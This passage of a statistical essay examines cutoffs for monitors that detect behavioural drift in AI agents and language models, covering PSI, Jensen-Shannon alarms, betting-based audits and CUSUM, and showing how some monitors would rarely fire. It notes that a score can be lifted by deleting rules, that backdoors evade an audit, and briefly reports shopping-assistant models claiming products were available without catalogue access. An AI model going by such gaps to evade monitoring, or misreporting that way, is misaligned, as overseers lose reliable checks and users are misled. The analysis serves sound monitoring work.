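| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.253 | 0.349 | 0.10 | 100% |
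| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.21 | 17% |

The abstract reports that contracts keep the settling level below 0.27. This matches the highest drift Bhardwaj observed, but three of the four fitted settling levels are higher. The sessions were too short to show where drift would settle. At a correction rate of 0.02, drift moves only about a fifth of the way to its settling level in twelve turns. Two models have a fitted level of exactly 0.500, which may be the largest value the fitting procedure allowed.

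The shape of the curve is also a problem. Under the model, drift that starts below its settling level rises fastest at first and then levels off, but GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by turn twelve. The fitted correction rates don't match the observed recoveries either. Mistral Large 3 has the highest rate in the table but recovered least often.

### An index of 0.90 for deployment

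Bhardwaj also defines a reliability index, Θ (theta), on which higher is better. It is a weighted average of compliance with the rules, one minus the drift score, speed of recovery, and performance under stress. The example code on AgentAssert's web page labels an agent "deploy-ready" if the index is at least 0.90. Neither the page nor the paper explains this cutoff.

In the paper's six-turn sessions, all seven models passed, with values between 0.908 and 0.956. When Bhardwaj doubled the sessions to twelve turns, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.930 to 0.892 and Mistral Large 3 from 0.908 to 0.881, so both would have failed the test of readiness for deployment.

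The index also depends on how many rules the contract contains. Removing the soft rules raised GPT-5.2's index from 0.949 to 0.975, because the agent could no longer violate them. Bhardwaj warns against reading the higher number as better behavior. But with a fixed cutoff of 0.90, an operator whose agent falls just short can raise its score above the cutoff by deleting a few rules.

A later test on the AgentAssert page raises doubts about the index itself. Three models acted as shopping assistants, and all scored below 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke hard rules four times and scored 0.823, and Mistral Large 3 broke them five times and scored 0.813. Both broke the rules by saying products were available when they had no access to the catalogue. GPT-5.3 broke no hard rules but was sometimes slow or incomplete, and it scored 0.688. A shop would probably prefer GPT-5.3 to an assistant that sells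 products the shop may not have, but the index ranks GPT-5.3 last, and moving the cutoff wouldn't change that ranking.

### The 0.877 alarm in Qualixar OS

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, April 2026) also uses the symbol Θ, but with a different meaning. The paper describes software for running teams of agents, in which several language models judge the agents' work and vote on whether to accept it. The software compares the distribution of each judge's recent scores with a reference distribution, and suspends the judge from voting if the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds Θ = 0.877. If at least half of the judges drift at once, it recalibrates all of them.

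Bhardwaj credits the 0.877 cutoff to *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, along with a calibration on "18K agent sessions" and a sensitivity analysis. That paper doesn't contain the number 0.877, and its experiments comprise only 1,980 sessions. Its nearest figure to 18,000 is 18,445, the number of sessions that would be enough to estimate a compliance rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Bhardwaj presents this figure as a reason to use a cheaper method and did not run those sessions. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies scoring weights by 20% and doesn't test a divergence cutoff.

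Perhaps a reliability figure from one paper became a divergence cutoff in the other because of the shared symbol. A value of 0.877 would be ordinary on the reliability index, just below the 0.881 that Mistral Large 3 scored in the longer sessions. Neither paper confirms this explanation, and the number may have another origin.

A Jensen-Shannon divergence cutoff of 0.877 is impossible or nearly impossible to reach, depending on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't specify. With natural logarithms, the divergence never exceeds 0.693, so the alarm can never go off. Some software takes the square root of the divergence, but that raises the maximum only to 0.833.

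With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the alarm is at least possible. Consider a judge that passes a share p of all outputs and later fails that same share. The average of the two distributions is then 50% passes and 50% fails, and the divergence in bits simplifies to

JS = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This reaches 0.877 when p is 98.3%, so a judge that used to pass 98.3% of outputs would have to start failing 98.3% of them before the software suspended it. A judge that went from passing 90% to failing 90% would have a divergence of 0.53 and keep its vote. Using finer score categories doesn't change this result much, because Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is never larger than total variation distance. However many categories there are, at least 87.7% of the judge's scores would have to move to other categories.

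The cutoff would never raise an alarm on the support agent as long as the agent used only its four existing actions. The largest divergence the agent could produce is the 0.855 bits calculated above, which happens when it issues nothing but refunds.

A high cutoff can be right when false alarms do serious harm, and suspending a good judge does some harm, but this cutoff allows almost any deterioration to avoid it. The paper's evaluation covers 20 tasks and a test of self-improvement. It doesn't report any case of the monitor catching a change in a judge.

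Other cutoffs in the same software have even less justification. One module looks for outputs that exploit a particular judge's weaknesses, and it warns when the entropy of the judges' verdicts is below 0.3. Bhardwaj writes that the module's defaults "were selected conservatively to minimize false positives" but gives no false alarm rate. This cutoff also seems to be backwards, because the module is meant to detect sharp disagreement between judges, but entropy is zero when they all agree and rises as they disagree. If five judges with equal votes split four to one, the entropy is already 0.72 bits, or 0.50 with natural logarithms, so only a unanimous panel would trigger the warning.

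### Amazon's learned bands

AWS's guidance for agents lists metrics to watch, including how often the agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it escalates to a human, but gives no numerical cutoff for any of them. Instead, it recommends the anomaly detection in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, which learns a band of normal values from past data and flags values outside it.

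AWS accepts fixed thresholds for obvious breakages but considers it a mistake to rely on them alone, because a metric can drift a long way without crossing one. Learned bands adapt to each agent, so a refund bot and a coding assistant don't have to share the same cutoff. The recommended baseline of two to four weeks is also far longer than Rath's 20 interactions. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would take 2,800 to 5,600 actions in that time.

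A band still needs a width, and AWS doesn't suggest one. The band also reflects only what has been usual for the agent. If the support agent has been issuing too many refunds since its first day, the excess will fall inside a band learned from its history.

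## How sample size and binning move a fixed cutoff

A fixed PSI cutoff of 0.1 doesn't adjust for the number of actions in each window or the number of categories. It can therefore raise a false alarm in half of all comparisons for one agent whose behavior hasn't changed, and almost never for another.

### PSI when nothing has changed

For small differences, PSI is roughly the sum over all actions of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / qᵢ. Here p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the observed shares in the current and reference windows, and qᵢ is the agent's true share, which is the same in both. Suppose the reference window contains n actions and the current window m, all independent. The difference p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ is then zero on average and has a variance of

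qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) · (1/n + 1/m)

Dividing by qᵢ and adding up over B categories gives the average PSI of an unchanged agent:

(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

PSI varies around this average like (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of B − 1 squared independent draws from a standard bell curve. There are B − 1 draws rather than B because the other categories' shares determine the last one. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, credits this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo and extends it to other divergences.

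With four action types and 50 observations in each window, a support agent whose behavior hasn't changed scores 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 on average, which is above the lower credit-scoring cutoff of 0.1. By the chi-square formula, its score exceeds 0.1 by chance in about 48% of comparisons and exceeds 0.25 in about 10%. With 200 observations in each window, it exceeds 0.1 only about 2% of the time.

The same formula gives a cutoff for any false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution* lists 7.815 for three degrees of freedom and 16.919 for nine. The operator multiplies the value for the relevant degrees of freedom by (1/n + 1/m).

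| Actions in each window | Average PSI, 4 categories | Chance of passing 0.1, 4 categories | 5% cutoff, 4 categories | 5% cutoff, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 48% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 17% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.078 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.012 | under 0.01% | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 0.0012 | practically 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0068 |

The support agent's PSI after its shift is 0.022. With 200 actions per window, an unchanged agent scores at least that high in about 53% of comparisons. Each window needs about 714 actions before a score of 0.022 passes the 5% cutoff, the score an unchanged agent exceeds in only 5% of comparisons.

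*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) shows that KL divergence is half of PSI, and Jensen-Shannon divergence one eighth, also for scores produced by chance. With four categories and 500 actions per window, the cutoffs are therefore about 0.016 for KL divergence and 0.0039 nats for Jensen-Shannon divergence.

By these ratios, Evidently AI's default cutoff of 0.1 on Jensen-Shannon distance corresponds to a PSI of about 0.08 with natural logarithms. An unchanged agent with four tools and 1,000 records in each window would virtually never score that high. With the same window sizes, an unchanged agent that uses forty tools equally often exceeds the cutoff in about 43% of comparisons.

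### More categories, and empty ones

Increasing the number of categories from four to ten triples the average PSI of an unchanged agent. At 200 actions per window, the average rises to 0.09 and the chance of exceeding 0.1 rises from 2% to 35%. An operator can cause this without noticing, for example by logging "order lookup" as several separate tools.

Finer categories can also reveal real changes. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example with ten risk groups that each start with 10% of customers, then change to alternating shares of 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, in the top band. If the lender merges neighboring groups in pairs, each of the five new groups still has 20% of customers and the PSI is zero. Splitting a category can never lower PSI, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether an increase came from a real change or from noise. The operator therefore has to fix the categories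 before setting the cutoff, and recompute the cutoff whenever the categories change.

The chi-square formula works well when every category has many observations. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated 10,000 pairs of samples with ten categories and 500 observations in each sample. The average PSI was 0.0183, close to the formula's 0.0180. With 200 observations in each sample, tests at a nominal 5% level had false alarm rates of up to 6.1% for PSI and 7.1% for KL divergence, but about 4.3% for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in the smaller sample and an expected count of at least 5, or more cautiously 10, in every category. Refunds make up 5% of the support agent's actions, so an expected count of 5 refunds takes 100 actions and a count of 10 takes 200.

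At 50 actions, the support agent fails both conditions, so the 48% and 10% above are rough. A window of 50 actions has a 7.7% chance of containing no refunds. In about 14% of comparisons, exactly one of the two windows has no refunds, which makes PSI infinite. Unless the software adjusts for the empty category, the true chance of exceeding 0.25 is therefore at least 14%, not 10%.

The chi-square formula is also inaccurate when empty categories are left out. Potgieter and colleagues left them out in a simulation with equal reference shares, which they treated as known exactly. With 50 observations and ten categories, 24% of samples from an unchanged population reached 0.25, while the formula gives 19%. With five categories, the figures were 2.3% and 1.4%.

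### Simulating the cutoff

An operator who doubts the formula can let a computer find the cutoff. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that works for nearly any divergence score:

1. Draw m actions at random according to the reference shares and calculate the share of each category.
2. Compute the score between these simulated shares and the reference shares.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Sort the scores and, for a 5% false alarm rate, take the value that only 5% of them exceed.

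The p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as high as the observed one. The simulation requires only the reference shares and the size of the current window, so the operator can commit to a cutoff before seeing the score.

Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations for each of several sample sizes. For ten equal categories, the 5% cutoff multiplied by the sample size was 17.05 at 1,000 observations and 16.91 at 10,000, compared with 16.919 in the chi-square table. For large windows, the chi-square formula therefore gives nearly the same cutoff as simulation, so simulation is unnecessary.

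Simulation can show that the operator has chosen the wrong score for small windows. At 50 actions, 7.7% of simulated windows contain no refunds and have an infinite PSI, so no finite cutoff on the raw PSI can keep this agent's false alarm rate at 5%. The operator could collect more data, merge refunds with another category, or set the cutoff the same way using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

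The recipe also treats the reference shares as exact. That is reasonable when the reference window is much longer than the current one, but a mistake when they are about the same size. Ba calculates that with five categories and windows of equal size, a cutoff meant to give 5% false alarms gives 31.5%. For the four-action agent, the false alarm rate is 27%. Drawing both windows at random in every repetition, from shares estimated by pooling the two logs, corrects this.

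### Whether PSI rises with sample size

After a small real change, the average PSI falls toward the true PSI as the windows grow, because the contribution from chance shrinks. That contribution is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for B bins and windows of n and m observations. Minitab's remark that PSI tends to increase with sample size is therefore wrong even in this case.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a population that had really changed, with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten categories, the observed PSI reached the 0.25 cutoff in 55% of samples of 50, 25% of samples of 100, 4% of samples of 200 and 0.03% of samples of 500. For the same change, a lender that rebuilds its model at 0.25 would do so more often than not with 50 customers and almost never with 500.

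The chi-square statistic, which is PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m), does rise with sample size when there is a real change, and Minitab may have had this in mind. But an operator with a lot of data who raised the PSI cutoff for that reason would miss even more changes.

### When every change is significant

Cutoffs based on chance variation have the opposite problem, because with enough data they flag any change, however small. Du Pisanie and Visagie took 100,000 customers in ten equal groups and moved 0.5% of all customers from one group to another, which gives a PSI of 0.0005. They expected most practitioners to consider such a population stable, but the test detected the shift at the 5% level in 99.99% of simulations.

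In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, which gives a p-value of 0.15% if the original 50% is treated as exact. But that 50% also came from a sample of 100,000 customers. Allowing for sampling error in both figures raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level.

One solution is to use a measure of size that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size that divides the change in each category by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighted by the reference shares. For the share of men, the effect size is 0.01. They suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant, but in a later example in the same paper, that cutoff would have missed several real shifts, and they used 0.05 instead. The support agent's shift has an effect size of 0.065, so it is practically significant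 under the 0.05 cutoff but not under 0.1. The measure also gives little weight to rare actions, and the rise in refunds contributes only 0.007 of the total.

In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) used PSI to compare the age, sex and cancer types of US cancer patients in 2000 and in each year from 2015 to 2020, with over 240,000 patients a year. Chi-square tests found significant differences in most comparisons, even after a correction for the number of tests. They also calculated Cramér's V, an effect size that, for two samples, equals the square root of the ratio of the chi-square statistic to the total number of observations. It never exceeded 0.09, which they classed as small. PSI reached 2.96 for age in 2000 and 2016, and they concluded that PSI detects real changes without the oversensitivity of the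 chi-square test.

That conclusion comes from a units error. The share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.55% to 16.54%, but the calculation uses 2.99 for the difference instead of 0.0299, which makes PSI a hundred times too large. The correct value is 0.03, which counts as no change under the usual bands. Cramér's V confirms the correction, because for two samples of similar size it is about half the square root of PSI, or 0.086 here. Since 2.96 was the highest score in the study, every comparison that Lu and colleagues made this way falls below 0.1 once corrected.

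With the correct units, the PSI bands therefore miss the aging of the patient population that the researchers had expected PSI to detect. The chi-square test detects it easily, but also flags differences between consecutive years that they considered negligible. A hospital planning its geriatric care might need to know that three more of every hundred patients are aged 65 to 69, but neither the 0.1 cutoff for PSI nor the 5% significance level is based on that need.

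### Testing against a tolerance

Another remedy is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any category's share has changed by more than a tolerance ε, using their Population Resemblance Statistic, or PRS:

PRS = Σ (p̂ᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

They treat the reference shares qᵢ as known. For small changes, PRS is almost the same as PSI, but it stays finite when a current category is empty. If nothing has changed, m · PRS follows the usual chi-square distribution. If the true shares have moved to pᵢ, it follows a non-central chi-square distribution, in which some of the bell curves behind the squared draws are no longer centered on zero. The distribution moves to the right by an amount called the non-centrality parameter:

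λ = m · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

The true shares are unknown, so the method assumes the worst case that the tolerance allows. With an even number of categories, the worst case is that every share has moved by exactly ε, half of them up and half down, which gives

λ = m · ε² · Σ 1/qᵢ

The cutoff is the value that this worst case exceeds 5% of the time, divided by m. For the support agent, Σ 1/qᵢ is 2 + 3.33 + 6.67 + 20 = 32, so with a tolerance of two percentage points, λ is 0.0128 times the number of actions.

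| Actions in current window | 5% cutoff on PRS, no tolerance | 5% cutoff on PRS, tolerance of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.0039 | 0.024 |
| 20,000 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000008 | 0.013 |

As the sample grows, the cutoff shrinks toward zero without a tolerance but approaches 0.0128 with one. The support agent's shift has a PRS of 0.026, so it triggers an alarm at 2,000 actions but not at 200. The cutoffs with a tolerance are approximate, because the theory assumes small shifts and two percentage points is a large shift for an action with a 5% share. The actual false alarm rate can be somewhat above 5%, and an operator can check it by simulating the worst case.

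A single sum over all categories can still miss a change larger than the tolerance. The cutoff has to be high enough to allow two extra points of refunds, which add a lot to PRS because refunds are rare. If the agent moves four points from lookups to replies, twice the tolerance, PRS settles at 0.0085 and the alarm almost never goes off in a long window. An operator who wants to enforce the limit in each category needs a score such as du Pisanie and Visagie's largest relative change. Their simulations used ten equal groups, six of which counted toward the score, and a tolerance of 20% of a group's size. The 5% cutoff was 43.0% with 1,000 customers, 27.2% with 10,000 and 20.7% with a million, so with enough data the cutoff nearly equals the tolerance.

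The PRS also has a second, larger tolerance, which gives the lender three levels of response. In Potgieter and colleagues' examples, the larger tolerance is twice the smaller. They set the upper cutoff so that a change within the smaller tolerance leads to a rebuilt model at most 5% of the time. They set the lower cutoff so that a change equal to the larger tolerance passes as acceptable about 10% of the time. The lender can therefore choose the risk of overreacting separately from the risk of missing a large change.

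### Who sets the tolerance

Potgieter and colleagues describe the tolerance as a reflection of the organization's appetite for risk, but their recommended formula ties it to the sample size:

ε = c · min √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / m)

The square root is the standard error of a share, and c is a multiplier, 0.7 in their main examples. They make this choice because the non-central chi-square approximation is valid only for shifts of about this size. But the tolerance then shrinks as data accumulates, so the large-sample problem comes back. With 100,000 customers, the formula allows the share of men to change by only 0.11 percentage points. When the share rises from 50% to 50.5%, the statistic m · PRS is 10, above the upper cutoff of about 5.6, so the bank would have to rebuild its model under the recommended settings.

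Du Pisanie and Visagie's advice to let the business choose seems better. They also allow a different tolerance for each group, such as a stricter one where defaults are more likely. A shop could accept a change of five points in lookups but only half a point in refunds. Someone who knows what a refund costs has to set those tolerances, and a statistician can then turn them into a cutoff.

A small tolerance also needs a lot of data. At a refund rate of 5%, the standard error of the refund share in a window of 200 actions is 1.5 percentage points, three times the half-point tolerance. The shop would need about 7,600 actions to cut the standard error to half the tolerance.

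### Correlated actions

All these calculations assume that actions are independent, as Ba does explicitly. But one angry customer can cause three escalations in a row, and one damaged shipment can lead to several refunds.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose the log consists of sessions with k actions each, and any two actions in a session have a correlation of ρ. The variance of each share is then larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, called the design effect, and the effective sample size is

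m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of actions if ρ is 0 and the number of sessions if ρ is 1, since all actions in a session are then the same.

If each window contains 500 actions, from 50 sessions of ten actions each, and the correlation within sessions is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 500 actions then provide as much information as about 179 independent ones. The correct 5% cutoff for four categories is 0.088, compared with 0.031 if the actions were independent. An operator who kept the 0.031 cutoff would have a false alarm rate of about 42%.

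Correlation within sessions can also make the usual cutoff too high. For example, if almost every conversation consists of one lookup and one reply, the shares vary less than they would with independent draws. The safest approach is to simulate by drawing whole sessions at random from the reference log until they fill two windows, computing the score between the windows, and repeating. This preserves any correlation within sessions, so nobody has to estimate ρ.

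### Short reference windows

More current data reduces the 1/m in the formula but not the 1/n. With 200 actions in both the reference and current windows, the 5% cutoff for the support agent is 0.078. With 2,000 current actions it falls to 0.043, but it stays above 0.039 however many are added. The running example's PSI of 0.022 is below 0.039, and even with unlimited current data the monitor would detect the shift only about 40% of the time. With four weeks of reference data at 200 actions a day (5,600 actions) and 2,000 current actions, the cutoff falls to 0.0053.

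An unlucky reference window also distorts every later comparison in the same way. Suppose 14 of its 200 actions are refunds instead of the expected 10, with four fewer lookups. About 13% of 200-action windows would contain at least 14 refunds. Against this reference, an unchanged agent has a long-run PSI of 0.0075. If the operator treats the reference as exact and checks windows of 5,000 actions, the 5% cutoff is 0.0016, and almost every window triggers a false alarm. Including the 1/n term raises the cutoff to 0.041 and prevents this. But because all comparisons share one reference, any remaining false alarms tend to come in runs, so a second alarm the following week only weakly confirms the first.

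A reference window can be too short even if it contains many actions. Five thousand actions from a single Tuesday include none from weekends or the end of the month, when customers may ask for different things. The formula treats them as 5,000 independent observations of normal behavior, and the resulting cutoff of about 0.003 can make an ordinary Saturday look like drift.

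## Cutoffs for monitors that look repeatedly

A cutoff with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate for a single check. If an operator runs the check on fresh data every day for thirty days and the agent never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the monitor instead retests all the data since launch, the tests share data and this probability rises more slowly, but it still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests.

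*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on a language model that grades another system's answers. The grader regularly re-scored items that humans had already rated, and after every new score a z-test at the 5% level compared its recent scores with the baseline. The grader never changed, yet the test raised an alarm in 75% of 60 simulated streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li describes this rule as standard industry practice.

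The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of looks. With thirty looks, each one is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.17%. For the support agent, with four action types and windows of 200 actions, this raises the PSI cutoff from 0.078 to 0.152. The higher cutoff makes the monitor more likely to miss real changes, and the 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm covers only the first thirty days.

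### Betting that the agent has changed

A more flexible approach puts the cutoff on accumulated evidence instead of a divergence score. The evidence can be measured as the wealth of a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets before each action that the agent has changed. The bettor chooses a multiplier for each possible action, and their wealth is then multiplied by the one for the action the agent takes. The multipliers must be fair, meaning they average at most 1 if the agent still follows its reference shares.

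A bettor who suspects the shift in the running example can use the ratios p/q as multipliers. These are 0.90 for a lookup, 1 for a reply, 1.13 for an escalation and 1.60 for a refund. Under the reference shares, they average

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.13 + 0.05 × 1.60 = 1

The wealth W after any number of actions is the product of the multipliers so far. Since every bet is fair, expected wealth never exceeds 1 while the agent is unchanged, whatever rule the bettor uses for stopping. Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process. Ville's inequality then limits how often it can mislead:

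P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If the probability of that were above 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the expected wealth, which can't exceed 1. The cutoff is therefore 20 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 100 for a rate of 1%. It doesn't depend on the number of actions, how often the operator looks, or the number of categories.

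The guarantee still requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If one refund makes another more likely in the same conversation, a multiplier of 1.60 on the second is too high, so the bettor should bet once per conversation. The reference shares must also be correct, because a bettor who learns from the data will eventually get rich from an error in them, even if the agent never changes.

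### How long detection takes

Once the agent has changed, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of KL(p‖q) per action, which is 0.0115 in the running example. A bettor who knows both distributions therefore needs roughly

ln(20) / 0.0115 ≈ 260 actions

At 200 actions a day, that is a little over a day. The standard deviation is large, about 220 actions, because most of the evidence comes from rare refunds.

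A real bettor needs longer because nobody knows the new shares in advance. A bettor who guesses that refunds have doubled to 10%, with an equal drop in lookups, needs about 370 actions, while one who guesses that refunds have tripled to 15% loses money on average and may never detect the change. A cautious bettor can spread the money over every possible set of new shares and let the successful bets grow. By a standard approximation, this takes about 1,000 actions, nearly four times the ideal number.

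### An auditing test for language models

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to test whether the current version of a model still behaves like the version a developer or regulator approved. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches to tell the two sets of scores apart, and its output determines the bets.

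For a batch of prompts, let sᵢ be the approved version's score on prompt i and sᵢ′ the current version's. The test multiplies the wealth by the betting score

S = Π (1 + φ(sᵢ) − φ(sᵢ′)) / exp(ε)

and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. The network's output always lies between −½ and ½, which keeps each factor positive. The network trains on a batch only after betting on it, so it can't profit from having seen the answers. Running both versions side by side also avoids the errors of a fixed reference window, provided the operator can still run the old version.

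Dividing by exp(ε) builds in a tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(s) − φ(s′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). So the bettor can't expect to profit from a change within the tolerance, and the cutoff of 20 keeps its 5% guarantee.

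The tolerance also makes the test miss some changes larger than ε. Richter and colleagues argue that the best possible bettor's wealth grows under any change beyond the tolerance, so the test eventually detects it. This holds when ε is zero but not in general, because wealth grows with the logarithm of the numerator, and this growth can be much smaller than the distance. Suppose the score is 1 for a refund and 0 for anything else, and refunds go from 5% to 8%. The distance is about 0.03, but if the two versions act independently, the best bettor's log wealth grows by only 0.0037 per prompt. Without a tolerance, detection takes about 800 prompts. With an ε of 0.0038, the wealth shrinks on average, even though the distance is eight times the tolerance. Because ε reduces the growth on every prompt, an operator should simulate which changes the test can still detect.

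The main experiments used Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers and saved ten versions during training. With the tolerance set to zero, a 5% significance level and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more distant versions. When the test compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

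They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and programming, to see whether this changed its toxicity. At the lowest tolerances, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at each of two tolerances above the estimated distance. If the true alarm rate were 5%, 24 runs would produce three or more alarms about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence against the guarantee.

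A comparison of the betting test with an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts, is also inconclusive. The repeated test raised 2 false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third, while the betting test raised 1 for one model and none for the other two. Li's results are much stronger evidence that repeated looks can do harm.

### Where the tolerances came from

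The chosen false alarm rate determines the cutoff of 20 but not the tolerance, which Richter and colleagues set by measuring the distance between model versions whose difference they already understood.

| Tolerance | Comparison that produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 8B with two sets of sampling settings | Detected all five fine-tuned versions |
| 0.0072 | Llama 3 8B with and without examples in the prompt | Detected a switch to Aya-23-8B in nearly all of 32 runs, after 100 prompts |
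| 0.0604 | Llama 3 70B with and without examples in the prompt | Did not detect a switch to Aya-23-35B in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |
| 0.076 | Llama 3 8B and a version tuned to refuse less | Top of the range tested for toxicity |

The smallest tolerance reflects ordinary variation in how people run a model. The alternative settings raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 1.2 and changed the maximum length and the range of words the model could choose from. The researchers wanted settings that were realistic but different enough to affect behavior. Another team could reasonably have raised the temperature only to 0.8 and got a smaller tolerance.

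The same rule produced two translation tolerances that differ by a factor of eight, because adding examples to the prompt affected the two original models differently. It raised the smaller model's average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, far outside that range. For the larger model, the same kind of prompt change raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, and Aya-23-35B scored 0.123. Aya-23-35B passed under the larger tolerance even though its average score was more than 50% higher than the original model's. Because the distance ignores direction, a deterioration of the same size would also pass.

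Basing a tolerance on benign variation is still better than choosing a number arbitrarily. If an operator lets users change the temperature and wouldn't investigate the effect, alarms for other changes of the same size would mostly waste time. But the distance measures only the size of a change. A shift of 0.0038 could consist of slightly ruder answers throughout or a few extremely toxic ones, and accepting one doesn't justify accepting the other. The temperature change may not be benign either, since a higher temperature could make answers more toxic.

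The less-refusing model represents a change that an auditor would presumably want to catch, so its distance of 0.076 makes sense as a ceiling that the tolerance should stay well below. This distance can never exceed total variation distance, so a tolerance of 0.076 would allow the support agent's whole shift, which has a total variation of 0.05. The ceiling is twenty times 0.0038, and the method gives no reason to prefer any particular value in between. Some routine training exceeded even the ceiling. A version fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic, and moved further from the original, than the model tuned to refuse less.

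These numbers also don't transfer to other setups. In a case study on toxicity, distance estimates for two of the fine-tuned versions rose as the network trained on more data, and hadn't leveled off when the data ran out. Richter and colleagues therefore average an estimate from early in training with one from late in training, to approximate what the bettor can achieve during a test. A team with a different network, batch size or number of prompts would need to measure its own tolerance.

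The researchers acknowledge two further limits of the test. It isn't designed to find backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. It can track several behaviors at once, but only with zero tolerance for change or a single tolerance for all of them together. An auditor who would accept some change in translation quality but none in toxicity has to run separate tests and correct for multiple testing.

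### Monitors with no end date

A 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm suits an audit of one new version better than a permanent monitor, because in a permanent monitor the bettor keeps betting while nothing is wrong. The ideal bettor in the running example loses an average of 0.0104 in log wealth per action while the agent is unchanged. If the change comes after thirty days, or 6,000 actions, the bettor needs about 5,700 more actions to recover the losses and reach a wealth of 20. A bettor who adapts the stakes loses less, but has learned mostly from data before the change.

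Control charts limit the frequency of false alarms, usually measured by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For normally distributed data, Shewhart's three-sigma limits produce roughly one false alarm a year on a chart with one observation a day. Because such a chart tests each point separately, it is slow to detect a small, lasting shift.

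CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds a memory. If Lₙ is the bettor's multiplier for action n, CUSUM computes

Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

If the wealth has fallen below 1, CUSUM resets it to 1 before the next bet, so old losses never accumulate. The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds one new unit of money before every bet:

Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

When nothing has changed, the expected value of Mₙ is at most n, the amount of money put in. An alarm at 20,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 20,000 actions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proved this for a wide class of procedures, those whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations so far. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a provable average run length for many problems without a known family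 of distributions.

A monitor can also keep the lifetime guarantee and still recover from old losses. Shin and colleagues note that it can start new bettors over time, as long as their initial stakes add up to no more than 1. For example, the bettor who starts on day k could receive 1/(k(k + 1)) of a unit. Later bettors start with less money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the monitor's age. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that controlling the false alarm probability often lengthens the delay.

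The table gives the approximate number of actions needed to detect the support agent's shift, for bettors who know both distributions. The agent takes 200 actions a day.

| Monitor | Cutoff | Guarantee | Change at the start | Change after 30 days | Change after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor from the start | 20 | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 260 | 5,700 | 182,000 |
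| New bettor every day, smaller stakes | 20 | Same | 320 | 860 | 1,470 |
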